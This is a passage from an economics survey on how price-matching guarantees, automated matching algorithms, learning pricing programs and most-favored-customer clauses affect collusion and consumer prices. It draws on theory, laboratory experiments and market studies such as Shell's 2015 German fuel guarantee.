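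Edlin objects that shops would also match the 19 if a customer could show that the offer was genuine, and the gain would then disappear. His evidence is anecdotal: buyers at a Harvard seminar said that shops did this whatever their advertisements promised. Todd Kaplan made the same theoretical objection in 2000 but, according to Pollak, accepted that promises tied to posted prices are more common in practice. Whether price beating helps buyers therefore depends on whether rivals match posted prices or the prices people actually pay.

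### Other reasons to promise

A seller may also offer a price-matching guarantee so that it can charge different customers different prices. Ivan Png and David Hirshleifer developed this explanation in 1987. Suppose a shop pays 10 for each unit and its rival charges 15. The shop has 50 customers, of whom 20 never compare prices and 30 always do. Without a guarantee, the shop earns a profit of 250 if it charges everyone 15, or 200 if it charges 20 and loses the 30 who compare. With a guarantee, it can post a price of 20 and match the rival's 15 for the customers who compare, which raises its profit to 350.

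Here the promise raises the posted price even if the rival never reacts to it, and buyers who don't shop around pay more. Edlin reports that in Png and Hirshleifer's model the entry of new sellers can raise prices for some buyers. Pollak, however, describes a special case from Corts in which the informed buyers are the less price-sensitive group and price-beating guarantees lower prices for everyone. In *Price Guarantees, Consumer Search, and Hassle Costs*, Baake and Schwalbe (2013) combine uninformed buyers with hassle costs. They find that guarantees have no effect on prices when searching is cheap, claiming is troublesome and few buyers are uninformed. When searching is costly enough and both sellers offer guarantees, the sellers may switch unpredictably between high and low prices.

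Sridhar Moorthy and Ralph Winter offer a more benign explanation, in which uninformed buyers can take the guarantee as a sign of low prices because the promise costs an expensive shop more than a cheap one. Take a shop with a unit cost of 14 that sells to 50 people at 18 and earns 200. Thirty of them know that a rival charges 15 but stay for the better service. If the shop promised to match, those 30 would claim the price of 15 and its profit would fall to 110. It would need 23 new customers at the full price to make up the loss. The rival already charges 15, so it can make the same promise at no cost. If only cheap shops offer guarantees, buyers can use the guarantees to find low prices without searching.

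That explanation holds only if sellers differ widely, some buyers find it hard to discover prices, and enough informed buyers will claim the match. If nobody claims, an expensive shop can also make the promise without losing money, and buyers can no longer learn anything from the guarantee.

### Telling the explanations apart

A price rise after a shop introduces a guarantee doesn't show which explanation is right. In *Price Matching in Online Retail*, Bottasso, Robbiano and Marocco (2023) derive such a rise from all three. Even signaling predicts one, because buyers who trust the promise stop searching, which lets the shop charge a little more. To distinguish the explanations, they look at what happens to competitors that make no promise, and at whether the shops offering guarantees were already cheap. The table combines their predictions with those that follow from the examples above.

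| Observation | Less undercutting | Price discrimination | Signal of low prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who offers guarantees | Close rivals, often all of them | Sellers with many uninformed buyers | The cheapest sellers |
| Posted price compared with a rival that offers none | About the same | Higher | Lower |
| That rival's price afterwards | Rises | Changes little | No clear prediction |
| Claims | Few | Many | Few |

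Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer (2005), in *On the Use of Low-Price Guarantees to Discourage Price-Cutting*, based a test on the comparison in the second row, pairing advertised prices for similar tyres on the same date from one seller with a guarantee and one without. Such pairs help separate the explanations, but they can mislead if the two sellers differ in service or location.

A competitor's failure to raise its price is also weaker evidence against collusion than it seems, because a large retailer may ignore a small one's guarantee. The explanations can also be true at the same time. Edlin argues that guarantees both discourage rivals from cutting prices and let sellers overcharge uninformed buyers.

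A more informative test would be to watch what happens when a shop that requires customers to claim refunds starts paying them automatically. If the guarantee discourages price cuts, prices should rise, because rivals can no longer win over customers who find claiming a refund too much trouble. If it separates informed from uninformed buyers, the shop loses its reason to post a high price, since everyone now gets the refund. If it signals low prices, automatic refunds make the promise more expensive for high-priced shops to imitate, so fewer of them should offer it.

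## Price matching in experiments and real markets

Shops choose whether to offer price-matching guarantees, so a price change after a shop adopts one may have another cause. In a laboratory, researchers can add or remove the guarantee while keeping costs and buyers the same.

### Guarantees in the laboratory

In *Are Low Prices Compromises Collusion Guarantees?*, Fatas and Mañez (2001) had pairs of people set prices over 50 rounds. Without price-matching guarantees, prices came close to the competitive level. When the rules forced both sellers to match, every pair quickly reached the collusive price. When matching was optional, almost all sellers chose it, and prices came very close to the collusive level.

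In *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, Pate and Datta (2006) tested optional price matching with identical products. Each unit cost the sellers 5, and ten computerised buyers would pay up to 10. Every four rounds, the sellers got a new rival and chose again whether to match, which left little time for retaliation to become profitable. Sellers offered guarantees 94% of the time. Average prices were 3.78 higher when matching was available, compared with a gap of 5 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

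Unequal costs weakened the effect. With unit costs of 2 and 8, the low-cost seller sells five units and earns 40 if both sellers charge 10. If it charges 7.99 and its rival doesn't match, it sells all ten and earns 59.90. The rival should not match, because it would be selling below cost. About half of the high-cost sellers matched anyway, and prices rose but stayed closer to 7.99 than to 10. With costs of 2 and 5, both sellers do best at 10, and prices ended up closer to 10 than to the competitive level, although they rose more slowly than with equal costs.

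Pollak tested a guarantee like Shell's on 180 students. In each of 15 rounds, one seller posted a price and the other saw it before setting its own. The buyers, again computerised, valued the product at 200 and lived along a street that cost 35 to travel from end to end. The first seller either promised nothing or promised to charge no more than a fixed markup above its rival's price. In theory, a markup below about 28 should lead to monopoly prices and a larger one should have no effect.

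| First seller's promise | Predicted prices (first seller, second seller) | Average prices charged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.50, 43.75 | 79.82, 68.99 |
| At most 2 above the rival | 183.50, 181.50 | 178.96, 177.17 |
| At most 33 above the rival | 52.50, 43.75 | 73.81, 62.63 |

People priced above the prediction even without an effective guarantee, but the small markup more than doubled prices. Without a guarantee, first sellers posted more than 180 in 76 of 450 cases, and in 39 of those the second seller undercut the first by so much that the first sold nothing. With the small markup, second sellers usually stayed about 2 below the first seller's price, because a deeper cut would not have won them more customers.

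The buyers in these two experiments knew every price and received the lower one automatically. The results therefore support the claim that guarantees weaken undercutting, but they cannot show whether real shops use guarantees to overcharge uninformed buyers or to signal low prices.

Dugar and Sorensen added buyers who find claiming a price match a hassle, and varied the share of such buyers across four one-round markets. Theory predicts the competitive price in all four, but prices differed significantly between them. Pate and Datta read the results as support for the collusive theory only where claiming is no hassle. Hassle costs seem to protect buyers in the laboratory too, but how well depends on how many buyers have them. Hviid and Shaffer, by contrast, predict that even tiny hassle costs are enough to protect buyers when sellers are alike.

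The effect also depends on whether sellers promise to match or beat a rival's price, and on whether they make output decisions. In *Pro-competitive price beating guarantees*, Fatas, Georgantzis and colleagues (2005) found that promises to beat a rival's price left prices the same or lower, and that fewer than half the sellers offered them when they had the choice. In the experiment in *Output Decisions and Price Matching*, where sellers make output decisions, the monopoly price is no longer the most likely outcome, and price matching benefits buyers when there are many firms.

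### Shell's guarantee and the noon price rise

Shell introduced its German guarantee on 27 May 2015 for members of its loyalty club. The guarantee covered most of the ten stations nearest to each Shell station but left out some unbranded ones. At the time, German petrol prices usually fell from a morning high to a low at around 5 or 6 pm, then rose again in the evening.

That pattern changed four weeks later, according to Cabral, Duerr and colleagues' *Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (2021), which covers North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. On 24 June, 150 of the 254 stations of Aral, Shell's largest rival, raised their prices by 3 cents a litre at 12:01. Within three hours, 168 of the 189 Shell stations had followed. Over the next few weeks, almost all Aral and Shell stations adopted the noon rise. Other branded chains such as Esso, Jet and Total did so next, and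 then most of the unbranded stations. The researchers found no midday price rises in the same period of 2014.

Fuel stations that change prices several times a day can punish a price cut within hours, so impatience is unlikely to limit collusion among them. Cabral and colleagues instead ask how sellers that don't communicate move from a low price to a high one. The first seller to raise its price loses customers until the others follow, and it can't be sure they will.

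In the model, Shell and one rival take turns choosing between a low price and a high one. If one seller raises its price and the other follows, both stay at the high price permanently. If the other doesn't follow, both charge the low price from then on. Joining a price rise also has a one-off cost that varies unpredictably, such as the risk of an antitrust penalty.

Suppose the prices are 5 and 4, the discount factor is 0.9 and production costs nothing. There are 2,000 buyers, of whom 500 always buy from Shell, 500 always buy from the rival and 1,000 are switchers who buy wherever is cheaper. Shell has just raised its price to 5. If the rival stays at 4, it sells to its 500 loyal buyers and all 1,000 switchers, and earns 6,000. Now suppose Shell's guarantee covers half of all buyers. Of the 500 switchers who would buy from Shell at equal prices, 250 can stay there and pay 4. The rival then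 sells 1,250 units and earns 5,000. The table shows the rival's options, in thousands.

| Rival's profit | Follows to 5 | Stays at 4, no guarantee | Stays at 4, with Shell's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| This round | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Later rounds, discounted | 45 | 36 | 36 |
| Total before the cost of joining | 50 | 42 | 41 |

Without the guarantee, the rival follows if joining costs it less than 8. With the guarantee, it follows if joining costs less than 9.

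The guarantee also reduces what Shell loses by raising its price first. While Shell waits at 5 for the rival to follow, it earns 3.25 instead of 2.50, because the guarantee lets it keep some of the switchers. In the model, Shell is willing to start a rise if joining costs less than 8.25, compared with 7.50 without the guarantee. If both sellers face the same cost, the rise depends on the guarantee only when that cost is between 7.50 and 8.25.

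The model does not fully fit the events. Aral raised its price first, and in the model Shell's guarantee has no effect on an increase that its rival starts. If Shell had kept its low price, it would have been the cheaper seller, with nothing to match. The guarantee could still explain why other chains followed once Shell had raised its price.

Another difference is that Shell's guarantee includes a 2-cent markup, while the model assumes that covered buyers pay exactly the rival's price. If Shell and a neighbour charged the same price and only Shell then raised it by 3 cents, the guarantee would reduce the gap for club members by just 1 cent, to 2 cents. The neighbour would therefore still gain by not raising its own price.

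### Did stations follow because of the guarantee?

To test the model, Cabral and colleagues used data on about 925 stations to examine whether those near a Shell were more likely to raise their prices around noon. They had no data on where club members lived, so they assumed that a station closer to a Shell had more club members among its customers. If the guarantee mattered, being close to a Shell should have affected stations on Shell's matching list more than it affected other stations.

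The results have the predicted sign. For stations a little over a kilometre closer to a Shell, being on the list raised the probability of a noon rise by an extra 5.4 percentage points, or 3.2 at the sample's averages. (The paper's introduction gives 54%, which does not match its own estimates.)

But this effect is a difference between listed and unlisted stations. The estimates imply that, in an average area, an unlisted station was about 4 percentage points less likely to raise its price at noon for each kilometre it was closer to a Shell. For listed stations, distance made almost no difference. The evidence therefore depends on why unlisted stations near a Shell were less likely to raise their prices. The guarantee may be the reason, but an unbranded discounter next to a Shell may also keep its price low to win Shell's customers, whatever Shell promises. The researchers control for brand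 and for how Shell chose its list, but the second correction relies on statistical assumptions that may not hold.

They also repeated the test with distance to the nearest Aral. Aral helped lead the noon price rises but offered no guarantee, so a similar result would suggest that stations were just following whichever big chain was nearby. The effect was close to zero or negative, and never statistically significant. This makes it less likely that stations were simply imitating a large neighbour. It doesn't rule out other differences between Shell's neighbours and Aral's, and it cannot show whether Aral would have started the noon rises without Shell's guarantee.

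Drivers paid more after the change. Cabral and colleagues estimate that on days when a station raised its price at midday, it charged about 1 cent a litre more for the rest of the day. They separately estimate that the average station's 1:30 pm price rose by about 2 cents. That estimate accounts for oil prices and school holidays but doesn't separate out other changes that affected all stations, so the guarantee may not explain the full 2 cents. They also cite Wilhelm, who found an increase of 1.68 cents after the guarantee.

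According to Pollak, Dewenter and Schwalbe estimated that the guarantee raised Shell's own prices by 2.4 to 2.8 cents. They found no significant effect for HEM, a smaller chain that had introduced a guarantee in April 2015. HEM's customers had to find a lower price with comparison software, generate a bar code and show it to the cashier within 30 minutes. Dewenter and Schwalbe suspect that this hassle made the guarantee ineffective, which would fit the theory. But HEM had only about 4% of the market, so its rivals may simply have taken less notice of it.

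### Tyres, electronics and groceries

Studies of other markets reach different conclusions partly because they examine different promises and partly because some measure the prices of the shop making the promise while others measure its rivals' prices.

Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer collected tyre advertisements from 61 American Sunday newspapers over three months in 1996. According to Bottasso and colleagues' summary of the results, prices rose by 10% as more firms offered guarantees. Yet Pate and Datta report that sellers with guarantees did not advertise significantly different prices from sellers without them. Both findings can be true if guarantees discourage undercutting across a whole local market, because sellers without them can then charge more too, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect. However, sellers in expensive areas may have had other reasons to offer guarantees.

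*Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees* (Mamadehussene, 2021) uses a model of the tyre market to estimate what buyers would have paid without guarantees. By this estimate, the guarantees raised the prices buyers paid by 1% to 8%. Price-sensitive buyers, who tend to be the poorest, paid up to 10% more. These figures depend on the model correctly describing how buyers search and sellers respond, because nobody observed the same market without guarantees.

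In 2012 the American retailers Target and Best Buy promised to match Amazon's prices. According to Bottasso and colleagues, Zhuo (2017) followed 150 electronics products on Amazon, which had made no such promise, and found that their prices rose by about 6% while the guarantees were in force. One would expect this increase if Amazon had less to gain from being cheaper, though Zhuo considers it consistent with price discrimination as well.

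Bottasso and colleagues studied NewEgg, a much smaller retailer that switches price-matching guarantees on and off for individual products. They tracked 87 products daily from May to October 2018 and used Amazon's British site, where the guarantee did not apply, to estimate what prices would have been without it. NewEgg's prices rose by 4.7% while a guarantee was in force and for up to five days afterwards. Prices for the same products on Amazon's American site did not change. The increase was about 9% for products that were easy to find through Google, while the prices of poorly rated products did not change significantly.

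The researchers conclude that NewEgg used guarantees to charge uninformed buyers more. Its customers had to find a lower price themselves within 14 days and ask for the difference, so many probably paid the higher posted price. The most direct evidence for this explanation would be how many buyers claimed the difference, but the study has no data on this. Amazon's failure to react is weak evidence against collusion, because Amazon could safely ignore NewEgg but not larger rivals like Target and Best Buy.

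Guarantees look less harmful when low-price shops offer them. Moorthy and Winter studied 46 Canadian retailers in 2002 and found that mainly low-cost, low-service chains offered guarantees, as the signaling explanation predicts. Bottasso and colleagues also describe a study by Chen and Liu in which average prices fell by 1.6% after Best Buy introduced price matching and a most-favored-customer clause, and rivals' prices fell too. Because Best Buy introduced the two policies together, the study cannot isolate the effect of either.

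Evidence from supermarkets is mixed. Hess and Gerstner tracked 114 goods in American supermarkets from 1984 to 1986 and found that prices rose by 1% to 2% with price matching. In Britain, Mañez (2006) compared three supermarkets in south Coventry after one introduced a guarantee in the mid-1990s and found that it led to lower prices. But the British supermarket had promised to *beat* its rivals' prices, which can restore the gain from undercutting. The fall in prices therefore fits the laboratory results for price beating and does not contradict the American finding. However, three shops in one part of a city are a small sample from which to generalize.

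## Price matching when the sellers are learning programs

The people who set prices in these studies could read a guarantee and work out that a price cut would win few customers. A learning program has to learn this by cutting its price and recording the profit. The effect of a guarantee on such programs therefore depends partly on which prices they try and how much their profits vary with price.

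### Refunds and repricing tools

Online sellers use "price matching" for two practices. A price-matching guarantee leaves the seller's posted price unchanged and gives the buyer a refund. A matching algorithm changes the posted price to equal a rival's, and the seller owes buyers nothing. Amazon gives its sellers a free matching algorithm. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues warn against confusing this tool with the guarantees that retailers such as Walmart offer shoppers.

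In the 10-to-20 market, if both sellers offer guarantees and one cuts its price from 20 to 19, it earns 450 instead of 500 in that same round. If there are no guarantees but the rival uses a matching algorithm that charges whatever the seller charged in the previous round, the cut to 19 earns 900, because the rival is still at 20. If the seller then returns to 20, it sells nothing in the next round, because the rival now charges 19. The seller earns 900 over the two rounds instead of 1,000, so a patient seller does not gain from a single cut.

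A seller does earn more by cutting its price several rounds in a row. Charging 19, 18 and 17 and then returning to 20 earns 900, 800, 700 and 0, for a total of 2,400 over four rounds, compared with 2,000 for staying at 20. An algorithm that reacts a full round late therefore cannot hold the price at 20 in this market, however patient the seller is. It does better if it reacts faster than the seller can reprice, or if products differ enough that a small cut wins few customers. Wang and colleagues describe a commercial service that can reprice a product every two minutes.

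### Two programs that both give refunds

The simplest learning seller stores no past prices and counts only the current round's profit. In the 10-to-20 market, its table of profit estimates has one row of 11 cells, one for each price. Suppose that each time the program tries a price, it moves that price's estimate 15% of the way towards the profit just earned. Two such programs, A and B, both offer guarantees with automatic refunds. A has been posting 13 and B 17, so all buyers pay 13 and each program earns 150. The accompanying table shows what each would earn by trying another price while its rival's price stays the same.

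| Trial | Profit with guarantees | Profit without guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at 13 | 150 | 300 |
| A raises its price to 16 | 300 | 600 |
| A raises its price to 20 | 350 | 0 |
| B stays at 17 | 150 | 0 |
| B cuts its price to 12 | 100 | 200 |
| B raises its price to 20 | 150 | 0 |

A gains by raising its price towards B's with or without the guarantees. Without them, B would gain by undercutting A. With them, B earns 150 at every price from 13 to 20 and less at any lower price, so it gains nothing by cutting its price.

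Suppose A's estimate for 16 is 100, because the rival's price happened to be low when A last tried it. A new trial earns 300 and raises the estimate to 130. A second trial raises it to 155.5, which is above A's estimate of 150 for 13, so A switches to 16. B has no reason to prefer 17 to 14 or 20, so chance determines its price. If A later moves above B, B becomes the cheaper seller and gains by raising its own price. Buyers pay the lower of the two prices, which tends to drift upwards.

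Price-matching guarantees push prices up most strongly early in training. Against a rival that picks all 11 prices equally often, a program with a guarantee earns the most by posting 20, averaging 250 a round, compared with 182 for posting 15. Without guarantees, the best price against the same rival is 15, which earns an average of 250, while 20 earns only 45.

As the programs experiment less, their profits depend less on the price they post. If the rival posts 15 in nine rounds out of ten and a random price in the tenth, posting 20 earns only about 7 a round more than posting 15. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. A single round in which the rival tries 11 lowers an estimate of 250 by 30. Learning may therefore be slow, and if both programs stop experimenting while they are posting 15, the price stays at 15.

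This account is inferred from the profits in the example, and no simulation here has confirmed it. If it is right, guarantees should matter most for programs that would otherwise compete. Calvano and colleagues found that programs without memory priced close to the competitive level, so a guarantee could raise their prices a lot. Their programs with memory already earned 85% of the possible extra profit, which leaves less room for an increase.

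Guarantees would also make the proof by Maiti and colleagues no longer reassuring. Without guarantees, programs in this market earn at most 100 a round if they could not have gained by replacing any price they used with another. With guarantees, two programs that always post 20 meet the same standard while earning 500, because no other price would have earned them more. Two programs that always post 12 also meet it, so we can no longer infer much about prices from the fact that programs meet the standard.

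Firms that fit a demand curve to their own posted prices and sales could misjudge demand even faster. If both firms guarantee to match prices, each sells 50 units whatever price it posts. Its fitted curve would show that buyers do not react to price, and the most profitable price on that curve is the highest one available.

### Unclaimed refunds and unequal costs

The trace assumed that every buyer gets the refund. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 buyers find claiming too much trouble and always go to the cheaper seller, and that both programs are posting 15 and earning 250. A program that cuts its price to 14 wins five customers but earns only 220, so undercutting still reduces profit. A program that raises its price to 18 loses five customers and earns 225. Because raising the price now reduces profit too, the upward drift stops. The programs would tend to stay at whatever price they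 first had in common.

In Hviid and Shaffer's theorem, hassle costs make undercutting profitable and high prices unstable. For learning programs, the loss from raising a price may also matter, because a few buyers who don't claim the price match could keep prices from rising even where a high price would be stable. Buyers who don't know the rival's price have the opposite effect, because they reward a program for posting a high price.

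Unequal costs make it harder for programs to learn to keep their guarantees. Suppose A's unit cost is 10 and B's is 17. If both match and the price reaches 20, B earns 150 a round. But while A is still trying prices at random, B must match many prices below its cost and loses an average of 100 a round, even if it posts 20. Without its guarantee, B could earn about 18 a round by posting 19. If B's program also chooses whether to offer the guarantee, it might therefore drop it long before A has learned to charge 20. A could then take the whole market at 16 and earn 600 a round, more than the 500 it would earn at 20 with B matching.

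### Automated matching in the laboratory

In an early experiment with matching software, Deck and Wilson (2003), *Automated Pricing Rules in Electronic Posted Offer Markets*, let sellers in a laboratory choose among three automated rules. Undercutting rivals led to prices close to the theoretical prediction, while matching the lowest price led to significantly higher ones. A trigger rule produced prices below the prediction. The programs followed fixed instructions, so only the people choosing them could learn.

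An earlier experiment, Deck and Wilson's *The Effectiveness of Low Price Matching in Mitigating the Competitive Pressure* (2002), is closer to a guarantee because the software matched prices for individual buyers. A seller's software could read the prices rivals had already quoted a buyer and offer the lowest. The sellers were people, paid according to their profits, and each session had 1,200 computerised buyers. According to the University of Arkansas' release *Old Strategy + New Technology = Increased Online Profits*, matching raised profits by more than 50% when three-quarters of buyers compared sellers, but had no overall effect when few did.

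In the market with many comparers, buyers who compared prices tended to pay more under matching, and those who didn't paid less. If sellers were using matching to overcharge uninformed buyers, the reverse would happen. The result fits the idea that matching weakens undercutting, which wins only the customers who compare prices. Claiming a match also involves no hassle, because the software does it.

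### Learning programs against a fixed rule

Later studies replaced the human seller with a learning program and kept the rival's rule fixed. In *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, Xu set a Q-learning program against four such rules in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. The competitive price in Xu's market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. One rule copied the program's last price up to a cap of about 1.66. For each rule, the table gives the prices on which all 1,000 runs settled and the lowest discount factor for the program at which Xu's theory predicts them.

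| Rival's rule | Program's price | Rival's price | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the program's last price, up to the cap | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.38 |
| Go one step below the program's last price | 1.93 | 1.89 | 0.92 |
| Charge the most profitable reply to the last price | 1.70 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Charge 1.93 if the program did, otherwise 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.48 |

A program that faces a copying rival in effect sets the price for both sellers, with a delay of one round. It can't stay cheaper than the rival for long, so it does best by raising the price until the rival stops following, which in Xu's simulations happened at the cap. The copying rule also requires the least patience from the program. When Xu lowered the program's discount factor to 0.5, prices stayed at the cap against the copying rule but fell to 1.70 and 1.66 against the undercutting rule.

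Without a cap, prices go higher. In nearly the same market, Wang and colleagues found that a firm using a rule to match the lowest price charged an average of 1.91 against a Q-learning program, while two Q-learning programs averaged 1.79. The firm earned about 5% more with the matching rule than it would have with a learning program. In a second simulation, with five sellers and demand estimated from the Chinese retailer JD.com's shopping data, a firm gained about 9% by using a simple rule.

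Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stability of a fixed rule, which responds the same way every time, whereas a rival program that is also learning keeps changing. They report that learning took about 40,000 rounds against an undercutting rule and 350,000 against another learner. However, much of that gap may come from their settings, which made random experiments fade almost seven times faster in the runs with a rule.

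Deck and Wilson found prices near the theoretical prediction with undercutting, while Xu, like Wang and colleagues, found prices near the monopoly level. These results are compatible because two sellers that undercut each other drive the price down, whereas a single undercutter stays just below the price of a program that gives weight to future profit and has learned not to respond with price cuts. The undercutter in Xu's simulations earned more than its share of the monopoly profit. A price-cutting rule can therefore help keep prices high if only one seller uses it.

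Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show how much these results depend on foresight. They trained a small language model to set prices against a rival that copied its last price. The model learned to charge the monopoly price when its training gave it credit for later profits, but when only the current round counted, it undercut the rival and prices fell to the competitive level. A price-matching guarantee should affect both versions, because it immediately reduces the profit from a price cut. This difference is the clearest reason not to treat tests of matching algorithms as tests of guarantees.

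Training against a copying rival also didn't teach the model to copy. Tran and Yu paired each trained model with a duplicate of itself, and the pairs charged about twice their cost and earned 50% more than they would have at competitive prices. But when they cut one model's price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the cut was profitable. Models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them did learn to copy its cuts. In four of nine runs, pairs of these models made a 10% cut unprofitable, but cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, much as small cuts are against a late matcher in the 10-to-20 market.

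In all these simulations, the researchers chose the matching rule. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, ask whether firms would choose it themselves. In their model, two firms pick algorithms that set a price in response to the rival's price, and can revise their algorithms only occasionally. The algorithms react so quickly that a firm earns almost nothing from a price cut before the rival responds.

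Suppose there are two possible prices and one firm's algorithm always charges the low one. The other firm does better to copy its rival's price than to always charge the low price too. Both charge the low price until the first firm revises its algorithm. Its best choice is then also to copy, but starting from the high price, and both firms stay at that price. Lamba and Zhuk prove that this is the only outcome for two standard types of demand. With more than two prices, at least one firm eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more.

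The firms in this model calculate their best choices and foresee each other's revisions, so the theorem covers how firms strategically choose software, not learning from profits. It also excludes algorithms that would make prices cycle, and the seller in the example profits from a late matcher through such cycles. Still, the theorem suggests that firms have reason to adopt matching algorithms without any agreement.

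### A model with both guarantees and algorithms

Simone Robbiano's discussion paper *Price–matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* models online sellers that track each other's prices, offer price-matching guarantees and use data to judge how sensitive buyers are to price. Its simulations cover 1,000 rounds with 10,000 buyers in each, but in the main simulations the sellers don't learn what prices to set. Robbiano derives the prices and guarantees from theory and holds them fixed, so the 30% markup in the version with equal costs is an input to the simulation. A further simulation lets sellers update their beliefs about buyers every 100 rounds, but this is not the same as learning what a price cut earns.

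The theory also depends little on the guarantee. Sellers with equal costs charge a high price until one deviates, and then all price at cost forever. That threat can sustain high prices without any guarantee. With the four sellers in the simulation, each gets a quarter of the profit every period by keeping the high price, or nearly all of it once by undercutting, so the high price holds at any discount factor above 0.75. Robbiano's proof likewise assumes that a small price cut wins almost the whole market, as it would if nobody had promised to match.

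Robbiano argues that high hassle costs help sellers collude by making undercutting less attractive, the opposite of their effect in the 10-to-20 market. Hviid and Shaffer's reasoning fits a learning program better, because the program responds to the immediate profit from a price cut whether or not its rival later retaliates. The automatic refunds that Robbiano recommends would remove the hassle that protects buyers in Hviid and Shaffer's model.

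The simulation results can't settle the matter because the paper's two tables contradict each other. One gives the levels of consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) and total welfare under each policy, and the other gives percentage changes from the same starting point, in the version where sellers' costs differ.

| Policy | Consumer surplus, stated change | Consumer surplus, change implied by the levels | Total welfare, stated change | Total welfare, change implied by the levels |
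|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on margins | +11.2% | −7.6% | −0.9% | −38.3% |
| Automatic refunds | +42.5% | +19.1% | +23.7% | −99.8% |
| Ban on guarantees | +28.1% | +11.8% | +12.4% | −99.8% |

At least one of the reported welfare levels must be wrong. Buyers value the product at 2 and the lowest seller cost is 0.8, so a sale can create at most 1.2 of welfare, yet the paper reports a starting level of about 603 per buyer. Both tables rank automatic refunds above a ban, but with errors this large the ranking is weak evidence.

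### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would train pairs of programs to set prices in the same market, with and without guarantees. A guarantee changes what each price earns but not what a program can observe or do, so both groups should have the same information and possible actions. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) provides a template, although it studies a different rule, which reserves some buyers for sellers that make deep price cuts. Banerjee trained 100 pairs of programs with the rule and 100 without it, giving all of them the same information and the same six possible price moves. After training, Banerjee forced price cuts to test whether the rule had made cutting more profitable.

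The most useful test of guarantees compares programs that count only current profit with programs that also count later profit. A third group should face a matching algorithm instead of a guarantee. The table lists the results to expect if guarantees work by removing the immediate gain from undercutting.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Add guarantees for programs that count only current profit | Prices rise well above the competitive level |
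| Give the same programs a rival with a matching algorithm | Prices stay near the competitive level |
| Increase the share of buyers who don't claim | The rise shrinks, then disappears |
| Force a price cut after training with guarantees | The cut loses money in the same round |

Researchers would need to record the prices buyers pay after refunds, because a program that earns the same whether it posts 13 or 20 may post 20 while its customers pay 13. They should also use small price steps, since large steps can hide the effect of buyers who don't claim refunds.

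Prices also depend on whether programs keep the same rival. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised test in which programs that did so reached higher prices in all twenty paired runs. Prices rose about as much when the part of the program that set them could not see the rival's price, and so could not retaliate against a cut. If groups with and without price guarantees change partners at different rates, researchers could mistake this effect for an effect of the guarantees.

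## Most-favored-customer and price-parity clauses: making a seller's own price cuts costly

A most-favored-customer clause makes it expensive for a seller to cut its own prices. Unlike a price-matching guarantee, it does not discourage a rival from undercutting the seller, so offering such a clause may seem odd.

### Cooper's two-period model

*Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion* (Cooper, 1986) explains why a seller can profit from offering the clause. In its model, two sellers set prices in each of two periods. A seller that offers the clause must refund first-period buyers the difference if it charges less in the second period.

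Suppose production costs nothing and each seller's sales per period are

$$12 - 2p + q,$$

where *p* is its own price and *q* its rival's. A seller that raises its price by 1 loses two sales, and its rival gains one of them. A seller's most profitable price is (12 + *q*)/4, so without the clause both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

Now suppose something holds seller A's price at about 4.29, and seller B knows it. B's best reply is (12 + 4.29)/4, or about 4.07. B's price increase sends some customers to A. A earns about 32.1 and B about 33.2. No other fixed price would earn A more once B has replied.

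The refund can hold A's price there. Suppose A charged 4.29 in the first period and sold 7.5 units. With B at 4.07 in the second period, A would normally gain about 0.14 by cutting its price to 4.02. With the clause, it would owe a refund of about 0.27 on each of the 7.5 units, or 2.01 in total. The refunds far exceed the gain because a small move away from the best price hardly changes a seller's profit, while the refunds grow in proportion to the cut.

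A also has to charge the high price in the first period, when B sets its price at the same time and cannot respond to A's. So if both periods count equally, A does best by raising its price less, to about 4.14.

| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit per period | B's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| A's price held at its best fixed level | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
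| A offers the clause, both periods count | 4.14 | 4.03 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| Both maximise joint profit | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Even at 4.29, A's price has risen only about a seventh of the way from 4 to the joint-profit price of 6, whereas mutual price matching can support a price of 6.

Cooper finds that at least one seller offers the clause in equilibrium. In the example, though, the seller without the clause gains more, so each would prefer that the other offer it. Neilson and Winter (1993), in *Bilateral Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Collusion*, prove that both sellers adopt the clause only if at least one seller's sales respond more to the rival's price than to its own. They call this assumption restrictive and unappealing.

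To see why, suppose both sellers in the example offer the clause and plan to charge 5 in both periods, earning 70 each in total. If B charges 4.25 in the first period instead, it earns 36.1. A's refund obligation then keeps A at 5 in the second period, so B can charge 4.25 again and earn another 36.1. B's total is 72.3, so B does better by undercutting A than by following the plan. This model alone therefore doesn't explain why the clause would be used throughout an industry.

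The products in the example differ, which limits what B can gain by undercutting A. In the 10-to-20 market, where products are identical, a rival could easily take customers from a seller bound by a large enough refund bill. Suppose A has promised to refund any later price cut to 400 earlier customers who paid 20, and B cuts its price to 19. A could win back the whole market at 18 and earn 800, but it would owe 800 in refunds. B can therefore keep all the customers at 19, leaving A worse off than if it had made no promise.

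Schnitzer (1994), in *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses*, compares the most-favored-customer clause with a "meet or release" clause, under which a seller must match a rival's lower price or release the buyer. In the model, two sellers offer an identical durable product for a limited number of periods, and new buyers arrive in each period. Meet-or-release clauses have the greater potential to raise prices in this setting. Like price matching, they reduce what a rival gains from a price cut, whereas most-favored-customer clauses do not.

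### Earlier buyers and simultaneous buyers

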